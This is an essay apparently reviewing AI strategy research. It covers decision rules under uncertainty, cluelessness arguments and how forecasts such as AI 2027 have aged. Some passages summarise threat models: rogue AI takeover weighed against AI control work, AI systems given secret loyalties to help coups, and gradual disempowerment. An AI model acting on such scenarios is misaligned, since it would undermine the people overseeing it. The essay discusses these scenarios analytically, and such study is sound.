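Research organisations want some foundational work, but they don't want people to explore indefinitely. Davidson has written that he would be very excited for people doing "blue skies" research, whose payoff is unclear at the start, to apply to Forethought. Forethought gives its researchers time to explore but tries to avoid questions that are interesting but not the most important. Someone starting on an unfamiliar concept can't yet know whether her question is one of these.

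A researcher should start without a theory of impact if the first step takes few resources, if she can tell from the work itself whether she is making progress, and if she has said beforehand what would make her stop. How soon she should start and how much more she should commit also depend on whether the work needs years of sequential thought and whether it could be useful in several different futures.

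Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they make decisions, has many possible test cases. One is John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which the interviewer in *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda* associates with mapping human concepts onto those an AI would use. Another is the question of when a mixture of AI systems and people counts as one entity. *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* discusses a small version of this question in a passage Ngo has since rewritten. Alice and Bob want to form a single agent that respects both their interests. If it can only maximise a weighted average of what each wants, it can't also value fairness between them.

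The table gives an example. The average counts Alice and Bob equally, and the last column multiplies their expected scores instead.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets her way | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Bob gets his way | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

An agent that maximises the average has no reason to prefer the coin toss over letting Alice have her way. Changing the weights doesn't help, because no weights rank the compromise first. An agent that maximises the product does prefer the coin toss. But once the coin lands in Alice's favour, the product is 0, so the agent would rather switch to the compromise. Neither rule produces an agent that both values a fair procedure and sticks to its outcome.

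The example passes easily. A researcher can take this first step in an afternoon with pencil and paper, and could try a dozen other rules in a few weeks.

This work probably also passes the test of needing years of thought in sequence. It starts with groups of two fixed members, then moves to larger groups, then to groups whose members can copy themselves or leave, and each step depends on the one before. If there are five steps and each takes a year, hiring more people won't finish them in one year. This is partly why Vaintrob and colleagues would start on some foundational questions now. But if AI systems could do each step in a month from 2031, someone could start then and finish the same year. The case for starting early therefore depends on AI remaining slow at conceptual work.

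The example does well at first on having **a standard of progress internal to the work**. Anybody can check whether a proposed rule prefers the coin toss and keeps to the result, and a proof that no rule can do both would also be progress. But meeting that standard doesn't show that the concept is useful. As Ngo says of mathematics, it is easy to invent well-defined concepts that are completely uninteresting.

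It is less clear whether a theory of agency would be useful in several scenarios. If one company runs thousands of copies of an AI system, its safety team has to decide whether to monitor each copy or treat them as one agent. If many AI systems negotiate for different owners, regulators have to decide when a group of them is acting together. A theory could inform both decisions. But courts already treat companies as legal persons without a deep theory of agency, and they might deal with AI systems the same way.

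The researcher has to state her own stopping point. She could give herself six months to find a rule that meets both requirements for two members, or to prove that there isn't one. If she succeeds, she could spend two more years on groups with changing members, then stop unless somebody outside her field has found a use for the results.

A stopping point can make a losing set of projects worth funding. Suppose 100 speculative projects would each cost 10 units to complete, and two of them would produce results worth 300 units each. Funding them all costs 1,000 units and returns 600. If the first stage of each project costs 1 of its 10 units, and the funder completes only the ten that look best, she spends 190. She gets the full 600 if both successful projects are among the ten. If the first stage gives no information about which projects will succeed, her choice of ten is random, and she expects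 to get back only 60 and lose 130. An early test therefore has to be informative as well as cheap, which is why the internal standard matters so much.

Projects without a stopping point may end for reasons unrelated to their merits. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes an AI policy research support project, which its creator froze after a funder turned it down. One commenter half-jokingly congratulated him, because brilliant people had spent years of their lives trying to represent knowledge in formal systems, usually with marginal results. The refusal didn't show whether this project would have done better.

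The conditions rule out some projects, so they also answer the objection that "it may prove useful" could justify anything. Suppose a researcher wants to design another scale of AGI levels. The first step takes little work, and she can imagine uses for the scale in many scenarios. But if no evidence could show that she had drawn the boundaries in the wrong places, she can't tell whether a second year of work has improved on the first. She should wait until somebody needs the scale for a particular decision.

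## Comparing kinds of research when the probabilities are unknown

A detailed strategy is most useful if its assumptions about how AI will develop are roughly right, while foundational work is most useful if there is time to finish it. A funder who doesn't know what will happen therefore has to compare projects that do well in different futures. Funders can use several rules to make this comparison, and those who agree on the facts can still choose different projects if they use different rules.

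### Three rules and an invented example

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects: a strategic plan, a set of gap-filling studies, or foundational work on what agents are. She considers three possible futures: AI advances quickly and becomes good at strategy, advances quickly without becoming good at strategy, or advances slowly. The plan is designed for the second future. The table gives invented scores for how much good each project would do in each future.

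| Project | Fast, with AI help | Fast, without AI help | Slow | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.33 | 1 | 8 |
| Gap-filling | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Foundations | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The plan scores only 2 in the first future partly because AI could later redo most of it.

A project's **expected value** is the sum of its scores in each future, after multiplying each score by the probability of that future. If the three futures are equally likely, this is the average score, and the plan has the highest.

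The **worst-case** rule ignores probabilities and picks the project with the highest minimum score. That is gap-filling, which never scores below 3.

**Regret** is the difference between a project's score in some future and the best score available in that future. If progress is slow, gap-filling scores 3 and foundations score 9, so choosing gap-filling gives a regret of 6. The regret is 5 if progress is fast without AI help, and 0 if AI help arrives. A funder who wants to minimize her maximum regret will also choose gap-filling.

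The weakness of expected value is that its ranking depends on the odds. If the chances of the three futures are 40%, 20% and 40%, foundations are worth 4.4, gap-filling 3.8 and the plan 3.2. Lowering the chance of the future in which the plan does best by 13 percentage points has moved the plan from first place to last. The worst-case rule avoids this problem, but it gives a very unlikely future as much influence as a likely one.

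The regret rule's recommendation can also depend on options nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes a fourth project worth 12 if progress is slow and nothing otherwise. No rule recommends it, since its average is 4, its worst case is 0 and its maximum regret is 10. But it raises the best available score in the slow future from 9 to 12, so the maximum regret of gap-filling rises from 6 to 9. The maximum regret of foundations stays at 8, which is now the lowest, so a funder following the rule would switch from gap-filling to foundations.

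### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a more flexible approach, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND. An analyst uses a computer to test each strategy in a very large number of plausible futures, rather than starting from one agreed forecast. She then finds the conditions under which each strategy does badly and looks for changes that would make it fail less often. The aim is a strategy that does reasonably well across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

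With three projects and three futures, she can do a small version of this by hand. She can ask what the odds would have to be for each project to win on expected value:

- The plan beats gap-filling if the chance of fast progress without AI help is above 2/7, or about 29%.
- Foundations beat gap-filling if the chance of slow progress is above 1/3.
- Gap-filling can therefore come first only if the chance of fast progress with AI help is at least 8/21, or about 38%.

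Two advisers who put the chance of slow progress at 40% and 70% both prefer foundations to gap-filling, so they can reject gap-filling without agreeing on a forecast. If one of them put the chance at 25%, the difference between their forecasts would affect the choice.

The funder can also divide her money. If half of each project does half as much good, half the plan and half the foundational work score 1.5, 6 and 5 in the three futures. The maximum regret is 4, compared with 6 for gap-filling, the safest single project. No other division among the three projects has a lower maximum regret. The mixture's average score, 4.17, is also slightly higher than gap-filling's. The mixture limits regret because the two risky projects do badly in different futures.

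This mixture scores only 1.5 in the worst case. A funder who wants to protect against that case should put eight-ninths of her money into gap-filling and one-ninth into foundations, which raises the lowest score from 3 to 3.67.

These results assume that half a project is worth half as much as a whole one. If half a plan does only a quarter of the good of a whole plan, the even mixture's maximum regret rises to 6.5, and gap-filling is better again. This might be true of a plan that stops before anyone has worked out how to enforce it, but it usually isn't true of a dataset, since half the entries are still useful.

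### What information is worth

The funder could also try to find out which future is coming before she chooses. The value of information is how much she can expect her decision to improve if she learns something first.

Suppose the futures are equally likely and she can learn which one will occur before she chooses. She would then choose gap-filling, the plan or foundations, and score 4, 10 or 9 respectively, for an average of 7.67. If she chooses the plan without learning anything, her average is 4.33, so knowing the future raises her average score by 3.33.

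She might instead learn the answer to a single question.

| What she learns | What she then chooses | Average score | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Plan | 4.33 | 0 |
| Whether AI help arrives | Gap-filling if it does, otherwise plan or foundations | 5 | 0.67 |
| Whether progress is slow | Foundations if it is, otherwise the plan | 7 | 2.67 |
| Which of the three futures it is | The best project for that future | 7.67 | 3.33 |

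Knowing whether progress is slow gives her 80% of the benefit of full information, while knowing whether AI help arrives gives her only 20%. If help does arrive, she gains a little by switching from a project that scores 2 to one that scores 4. If it doesn't, the plan and foundations have the same average score, so she still doesn't know which to prefer.

Answering the single question looks even better once she counts the cost. If building the full picture uses 40% of her budget and reduces every score in proportion, her average falls from 7.67 to 4.6. If finding out whether progress is slow uses 10%, her average is 6.3.

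This supports people who prefer bounded questions to a complete model, but it also supports some strategy work. The funder can see that one question is worth four times as much as the other only because she has a rough table of projects, futures and scores. The table doesn't have to be very accurate, though. At odds of 40%, 20% and 40%, the best project changes, but the question about slow progress is still the better one to study, worth 2 compared with 1.2 for the question about AI help.

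Real research can also be wrong. If a study of slow progress is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, it is worth 1.53, a little over half as much as a perfect answer. If it is right less than about 53% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the funder would do better to ignore it and pay for the plan.

### When the sign is unknown

Every score in the example is positive, so even a poor choice does some good. Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, found that grants to AI work often risked doing harm. In a comment on *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, a 2021 essay by Linchuan Zhang, he wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related intervention for its effect on the long-term future, he found it "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". He therefore spent most of his effort on creating knowledge and training people.

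Holden Karnofsky has a similar view of AI safety work. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that it does good at less than 51%, and only slightly above 50% once people have learned about enough strange considerations. Karnofsky still thinks AI safety is a great cause to work in. Schmied tentatively guesses there is a 60% chance that AI safety work has been good on balance so far.

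Schmied's list includes several ways the harm could happen:

- Bad regulation could make a conflict between great powers more likely.
- Activists could turn people against AI safety.
- Safety research could speed up AI progress or give people a false sense of security.
- Work that prevents an AI takeover could make it easier for a group of people to seize power, which might be worse.
- If AI systems have interests that matter morally, methods for controlling them could cause a great deal of suffering.

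A 60% chance of doing good isn't enough to justify a project, because the harms might be larger than the benefits. If the harms are on average 1.5 times as large, the project only breaks even. With a 51% chance, it breaks even if the harms are just 4% larger.

Uncertainty about whether an action would help or harm (sign uncertainty) can make research more valuable. If a funder is considering a campaign that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, its expected value is 0, so she has no reason to pay for it. If she could learn the sign first, she would run the campaign only when it helps, and her expected gain would be 5 units. If her research had an 80% chance of getting the sign right, her expected gain would still be 3 units.

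One investigation may not settle the sign. Suppose 20 undiscovered considerations each have a 10% chance of reversing the conclusion, independently of the others. Today's conclusion is right if the number of reversals is even. For *n* considerations, the probability of this is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is about 50.6% when *n* is 20. If acting on the conclusion gains 10 units when it is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, the expected value is only about 0.12 units.

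| Considerations still undiscovered | Chance the conclusion is right | Expected value of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.6% | 0.12 |
| 19 | 50.7% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 1.07 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 3.28 |
| 1 | 90% | 8 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 |

Settling only one of the 20 considerations adds about 0.03, while settling the last one adds 2. In the example with three futures, by contrast, a single question gave most of the benefit. If AI strategy is like this table, filling gaps one at a time will seem almost useless until nearly all of them are filled. That is a good argument for a comprehensive strategy, but it is also discouraging for anyone who wants to write one, because they have to find nearly every consideration before their plan is much better than a coin toss.

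The table assumes that every consideration is equally able to reverse the conclusion. In practice, some probably matter much more than others. If a researcher can settle the most important ones early, the first few answers will again be worth the most. People who want a complete picture and people who don't therefore disagree in large part about whether she can recognise those considerations early.

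### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks there is a deeper problem than not knowing whether a strategy's overall effect is good or bad. Under what he calls unawareness, people can describe some outcomes only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. He concludes that impartial altruism, the aim of improving the total welfare of everyone who will ever exist, can't justify preferring any strategy to any other. He means that people can't compare the strategies, not that the strategies are equally good.

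In his latest version of the argument, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, starts from three premises:

1. **Normative:** to prefer one action for its effect on total welfare, people need grounds for expecting that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. **Conceptual:** if people understand the consequences vaguely enough, they have no grounds for thinking that one action's expected value is higher than another's, lower, or the same.
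3. **Empirical:** people's understanding of any action's total consequences is that vague.

Suppose the funder thinks two sets of odds are equally defensible: equal odds, and odds of 40%, 20% and 40%. The plan has a higher expected value than foundations on the equal odds (4.33 to 4), but a lower one on the others (3.2 to 4.4). On DiGiovanni's rule, one strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every set of odds that the evidence leaves open. Neither project does, so the two are incomparable, meaning that she can't rank them.

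This differs from a tie, because adding 0.1 to one of two equal projects would make it better. Here, adding 0.1 to foundations still leaves it behind on the equal odds, by 4.33 to 4.1, while adding 0.5 would put it ahead on both sets of odds. So incomparable projects can become comparable, but only through a large enough improvement or better evidence about the odds.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applied this to AI control, meaning methods for preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In one of his cases, the work lowers the chance that a rogue AI permanently takes over by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance that benevolent humans control the future by 1 point and the chance that malevolent humans do by 0.1 points, and the rest goes to other outcomes. He scores a future controlled by the rogue AI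 at 0.7, one controlled by malevolent humans at −0.2 and the other outcomes at 0.

If the benevolent future is worth 2, the work has a value of 0.0058. If it is worth only 0.2, the value is −0.0122, even though the work changes the probabilities in the same way. The benevolent future has to be worth more than about 1.4 for the work to do good. DiGiovanni considers it possible that benevolent humans would reflect less carefully or cooperate less than a rogue AI, though most people would expect them to do much better. He describes his ranges as wild guesses. The example shows only that whether AI control does good or harm depends on the value of the benevolent future, which nobody has measured.

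### Disputed steps

People have objected to all three premises. The table gives some of the objections that DiGiovanni discusses, with his replies.

| Premise | Objection | DiGiovanni's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | People always have to choose something, so no two options are incomparable (Soares, Bergman) | Having to choose doesn't show which option has better consequences |
| Normative | Some actions are obviously better for the world than others (Chappell, Mogensen) | Nobody can see total consequences directly, so this belief is only as good as the reasoning about them |
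| Conceptual | People's guesses are slightly better than chance, which is enough (Lewis) | Success in forecasting the near future is weak evidence about effects on this scale, and it's unclear how much weight to give it |
| Conceptual and empirical | Everyday decisions involve the same kind of vagueness, and people can make those (Ngo) | People understand everyday decisions much better, and have fewer past reversals to worry about |
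| Empirical | Unknown good and bad effects cancel out (MacAskill, Soares) | There is no reason to think they balance exactly |

An example helps explain the dispute about cancelling. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of AI systems, then realises that misaligned systems could use people's sympathy to gain power. She has learned that such campaigns can backfire in ways she had missed, so she should probably change her view of the effects she still hasn't thought of. But it is hard to say how much she should change it. One reader, Robi Rahman, replied that if a discovery shows which way her estimates are biased, she can correct them, so she isn't clueless. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't show what the overall correction should be.

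Another objection is that a person with incomparable options can make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose the funder holds the plan with a bonus of 0.1. She can't rank it against foundations, so she might swap it for foundations. She can't rank foundations against the plan without the bonus either, so she might swap again, losing the 0.1 and gaining nothing. DiGiovanni replies that the objection depends on a disputed principle, that a person should consider only the options still open to her and not how she got there. The funder could also avoid the loss by refusing any trade that leaves her with a worse version of something she gave up earlier.

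DiGiovanni feels relatively confused about the normative premise and about whether people should always form a best guess, and he expects new criticism of these points to be the most productive. In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for critiques, which attracted 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay on third actions and mixed actions (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). The joint runners-up were Magnus Vinding's essay on degrees of justification and Impartial Partially's essay on a person-centred way of setting some consequences aside. According to the results page, the judges saw some promise in these approaches but hadn't significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is weak evidence of how the argument would fare with people who didn't already take it seriously.

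The empirical premise seems easier to accept for effects on the whole universe than for effects over the next 20 years. A funder who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe in her own lifetime can leave out space colonisation and the welfare of beings in the distant future. She is still uncertain about politics and technology, but she has better evidence about those. DiGiovanni's argument applies to people who choose a project for its effect on everyone, everywhere and for all time. It doesn't rule out acting on values like the funder's, or on duties such as honesty.

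If the argument succeeds, it also doesn't favour any particular kind of research. A funder couldn't use it to reject a grand strategy and then pay for datasets because they seem safer, since she would need a reason to expect the datasets to have better total consequences.

### Does trying to plan beat not trying?

One worry about AI safety work is that it makes human extinction less likely, and some of the futures it makes possible could contain more suffering than an empty one. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, thinks this kind of pessimism goes too far. He replied to it in the discussion of MichaelStJules (2021), *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale).

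Byrnes asks readers to imagine two equally skilled teams that have an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game. One studies the rulebook and plans for different situations, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team has no feedback and may come up with some bad ideas, but Byrnes would still bet on it. Likewise, he thinks much AI safety research is easily better than making no preparations.

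The board game is a good answer to the claim that planning is pointless without feedback, but it leaves out some of what makes AI strategy difficult. The players know the correct rules and what counts as winning, and their preparation doesn't change the game or help their opponents. A safety researcher may be unsure what a good outcome is, and a careless company can learn from her published work.

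MichaelStJules agreed that unpublished research is mostly harmless apart from the time it takes, but did not accept that it must do good. Learning about a new way for AI to go wrong had mainly made MichaelStJules less sure about almost every intervention and more interested in spreading effort across several. Publishing the research was a larger concern, because readers with different values might use the results differently.

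Byrnes thought some publications would help under some plausible views and do no harm under any of them. His example was an analysis of what happens if a cosmic ray changes a single bit in an AI system's memory. He put most technical safety research in this group, and suspected that Muehlhauser's pessimism was mostly about governance. MichaelStJules thought much more of the technical work could either help or do harm than Byrnes did. They didn't settle the disagreement, which would probably have required going through the projects one by one.

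They also disagreed about what happens when people get slightly better at aligning AI. Byrnes compared aligning AI to throwing darts. The bullseye is a future people want. Other parts of the board are futures with enormous suffering, which an AI might produce by pursuing a distorted version of human values. Missing the board results in an AI with no interest in conscious beings, which leaves an empty future.

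Suppose hitting the bullseye is worth 10, hitting the rest of the board −10 and missing 0. If people start with a 5% chance of hitting each, the expected value is 0. If better aim raises these chances to 20% for the bullseye and 30% for the rest of the board, the expected value falls to −1. But if every dart already hits the board, raising the chance of a bullseye from 20% to 50% improves the expected value from −6 to 0. Research that improves aim can therefore do harm or good, depending on how well people already aim.

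Byrnes thought developers would try obvious methods that get an AI's goals close to the intended ones anyway, so making those methods more precise would help. He said this depended on the kind of AI he expected, and that he had a conflict of interest. MichaelStJules wasn't convinced that more precision would reduce the risk of suffering even then. This disagreement is narrower than whether planning is better than not planning, and research on how AI systems acquire goals could inform it.

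### Is research exempt because it only informs?

One could argue that research is safe because people can always decide later what to do with it. Rozendal and colleagues used a version of this argument to claim that strategy research rarely does direct harm. Decision theory partly supports it. If information is free and one person uses it to make her own decision, its expected value to her can't be negative, because she can ignore it. This assumes that she interprets it correctly and that nobody else reacts to it.

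Published research doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose the funder learns whether progress will be slow, which was worth 2.67 to her in the earlier example, and publishes the answer. If the answer is that progress will be fast, a developer who reads it might race ahead and do 4 units of harm. The chance of fast progress is two in three, so the expected harm is also 2.67, which cancels the value of the answer. If the race would do more than 4 units of harm, she should keep the answer to herself or not pay for the study.

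Developers may also respond to better safety methods by taking more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a model in which this extra risk can cancel the entire benefit of safety work, or even exceed it. Suppose a new method cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 4% to 2% each time a company releases a powerful system. If the company releases two systems instead of one because the method makes it feel safer, the total risk is still almost 4%. If it releases three, the total rises to about 5.9%.

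Research can also affect the world through the people who do it. According to Schmied, AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. So creating knowledge and training people, which Muehlhauser prefers, could still do more harm than good, because some of those people may speed up AI development. Dafoe thinks most of the value of governance research comes from its effects on researchers. If so, most of its possible harm may come from those effects too.

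DiGiovanni doesn't exempt research either. He thinks people with much more evidence and better concepts could plausibly compare some actions, but that leaving decisions to better-informed successors also has effects nobody can weigh up. His conclusion about research follows only if his premises apply to small, private projects as well as large public ones. The effects of spending an afternoon checking whether a campaign could backfire, with no plan to publish, seem easier to judge than those of the campaign itself. But someone who fully accepts his argument would say that even small actions can have enormous unknown consequences, and that estimating the size of those consequences doesn't show whether they are good or bad.

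For a funder who doesn't go that far, the risk depends more on who can use the result than on whether the project is strategic, narrow or foundational. A private study of whether her campaign might backfire mostly affects her own decision. A public dataset on AI training gives the same facts to regulators and to companies trying to catch up, and a theory of how agents reason could help people build more capable agents as well as safer ones. Before paying for any of them, she should ask who else would act on the result and whether she could still withhold it after seeing it.

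## How past strategic pictures and targeted findings have aged

### The picture that came into focus in 2023

Some strategic claims are now old enough to check. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a 2023 post, called for combined models of the AI transition and claimed they were now easier to build because important parts of the strategic picture had become clearer.

One of these was timing. According to the post, the success of large language models made it plausible that AGI would arrive in 5 to 10 years, between 2028 and 2033. Many forecasters have since moved in that direction. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that the typical expert forecast went from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. But forecasters can agree and still be wrong, and they define AGI in different ways.

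The post also predicted that compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, would be the main bottleneck. It concluded that only a few companies could plausibly build AGI, and named DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with research groups at Meta and Google. Most of that list has held up. The post also cited the small number of serious competitors that had appeared in the previous five years as a sign that one of the existing companies would build AGI first, but Elon Musk founded xAI within months of its publication.

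Compute still limits who can compete, but someone who followed only chip purchases would have missed the latest speedup at Anthropic. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

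According to the 2023 post, China was increasingly unlikely to reach AGI before the United States. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. They suspected the real gap was larger, because no Chinese model seemed to match one that Anthropic had built earlier in the year. So the post's forecast may still be right. But a lead of several months gives the US little time to slow down for safety, and that lead could disappear if somebody steals an American company's model.

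The post's view of language models has aged badly. It described them as "simulators" that imitate the people who wrote their training text, rather than as agents, and concluded that AI could therefore help with alignment research before it was fully aligned. Companies now train models to work as agents, often for hours at a time. The post's conclusion about alignment research has held up better, since the automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiment found ways to correct known faults in small models.

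The last sign of progress was promising new research agendas such as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Researchers still study versions of this problem, for example by looking inside models for signs of lying, but nobody has a general solution. The post did acknowledge that none of the work then under way might solve the central part of alignment.

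A funder who accepted the whole strategic picture in 2023 would have been right to focus on a few American companies and to prefer projects that could finish within ten years. She would have been less prepared for AI that speeds up its own development, or for how closely Chinese developers followed the American companies.

### AI 2027 and its changing grades

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made more detailed predictions in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then its research, and builds superintelligence during 2027. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

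AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the group's own comparison of the scenario with events, published in February 2026.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | It reached 74.5% |
| The leading company has $18 billion in annualised revenue | OpenAI had about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this by October |
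| OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors | The top US companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| AI assistants can order food or check a budget, but few people use them | This was about right |

For each numerical prediction, the group estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means reality kept pace and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. By simple division, the value for SWE-bench Verified is about 0.2, because the scenario predicted that the score would rise 13 points from 72% and it rose only 2.5.

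The group's overall figure was about 65%. The median of the individual predictions was higher, at 84%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged the results by category to give compute less weight. This seems reasonable, but it shows how much a grade can depend on the method of averaging, especially when people grade their own work.

There was also a dispute about how to measure how much AI speeds up research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the score for this was low mostly because they had revised their starting estimate. They now thought AI had been less useful in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario, so AI was behind the scenario's schedule even if it had since improved at the predicted rate.

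In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. The rise from 65% doesn't show how much reality had caught up with the scenario, because they had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and late-2025 compute predictions from the comparison. They judged the scenario's section on China inaccurate, since the Chinese government didn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects as predicted. American companies also hadn't reached the level of security OpenBrain has in the scenario.

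The August update also included a simple way to predict when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. It assumes that the speedup from AI, minus 1, grows exponentially. If programmers now work *U* times as fast as they would without AI, and *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the speedup after *t* months is

1 + (*U* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*).

Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo estimates a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20 at the point where AI could replace the programmers. With these estimates, the formula gives about 21 months, or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it gives about 15 months, or November 2027. The forecast therefore shifts by half a year depending on how much one trusts employees' impressions of their own productivity.

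Kokotajlo's full model gave similar dates whether he based it on this speedup, on company revenue or on METR's measurements. He saw this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured inputs that fitted its existing views.

Less than three months later, METR's findings surprised them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4%. All the forecasters now thought an AI that could replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

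That forecast relies heavily on evidence that outsiders can't examine. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's estimate of the overall speedup also ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who said the report "is missing too much".

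Other critics disagree about what the evidence implies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the scenario predicted. He finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He also argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people surprised by METR's result should have expected it from what the companies had already published.

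The main idea of *AI 2027*, that automating AI research would come first and speed up everything else, has held up well so far. Its dates have been much less stable. AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, and the February 2026 grading suggested that the rapid phase would probably happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027. A funder who started a three-year project based on the February forecast would have had good reason to reconsider the project by November.

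Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a longer forecasting record. In 2021, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander calls it remarkably accurate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though it placed US limits on chip exports to China two years late, in 2024 rather than 2022, and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. This is good evidence that detailed scenarios can be useful, but Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and people tend to remember successful forecasts more than failed ones.

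### When a narrow finding enters a big model

Most of the error in Ajeya Cotra's forecast based on biological anchors came from one of its many estimates. She and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they assumed that better algorithms would let developers do about 30% more with the same computing power each year. The real figure was about 200%, according to a review by Alexander that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

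Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. Improvement of 30% a year lets developers do 3.7 times as much with the same hardware, while improvement of 200% a year lets them do 243 times as much.

The lower figure came mainly from a typical gap-filling project, Hernandez and Brown's study of progress on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on that task, while frontier AI still had a lot of room for improvement. Even an accurate measurement could therefore have misled anyone who applied it to frontier models.

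Cotra had said this was the estimate she was least sure of. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that a complicated model like hers might depend on one or two inputs, though he expected the main problem to be the price of computing power. A second study of algorithms, on harder tasks, would probably have improved the forecast more than adding detail to the rest of the model.

### Scoring the 2019 prediction

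In 2019, Max Daniel expected few new insights from strategy research, except on questions closely tied to carrying out a plan. Convergence hoped to prove him wrong.

Daniel seems to have been mostly right about whether Convergence would find important strategic ideas. Convergence published a strategy and a long list of questions, but it is hard to name a decision that either changed. Across the wider field, there are at least three serious candidates for important strategic ideas found after 2019.

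The first is the risk of AI-enabled coups, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that do those jobs might not refuse. The paper identified three dangers: leaders could replace staff with AI that is loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into widely used AI, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself.

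Researchers had worried for years that someone might use AI to take over. The paper's contribution was to break that danger into parts people could address. For example, a company can write rules against helping with a coup and let outsiders check a model for secret loyalties. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The paper recommended this kind of rule, but companies had several reasons to adopt one, so it's hard to say how much credit the paper deserves.

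Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the second candidate in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and economies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people could slowly lose influence even if no AI system ever rebels. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, published a few months before Daniel's comment, had already described a slow loss of control, but *Gradual Disempowerment* explained much more fully how institutions could drift away from human interests.

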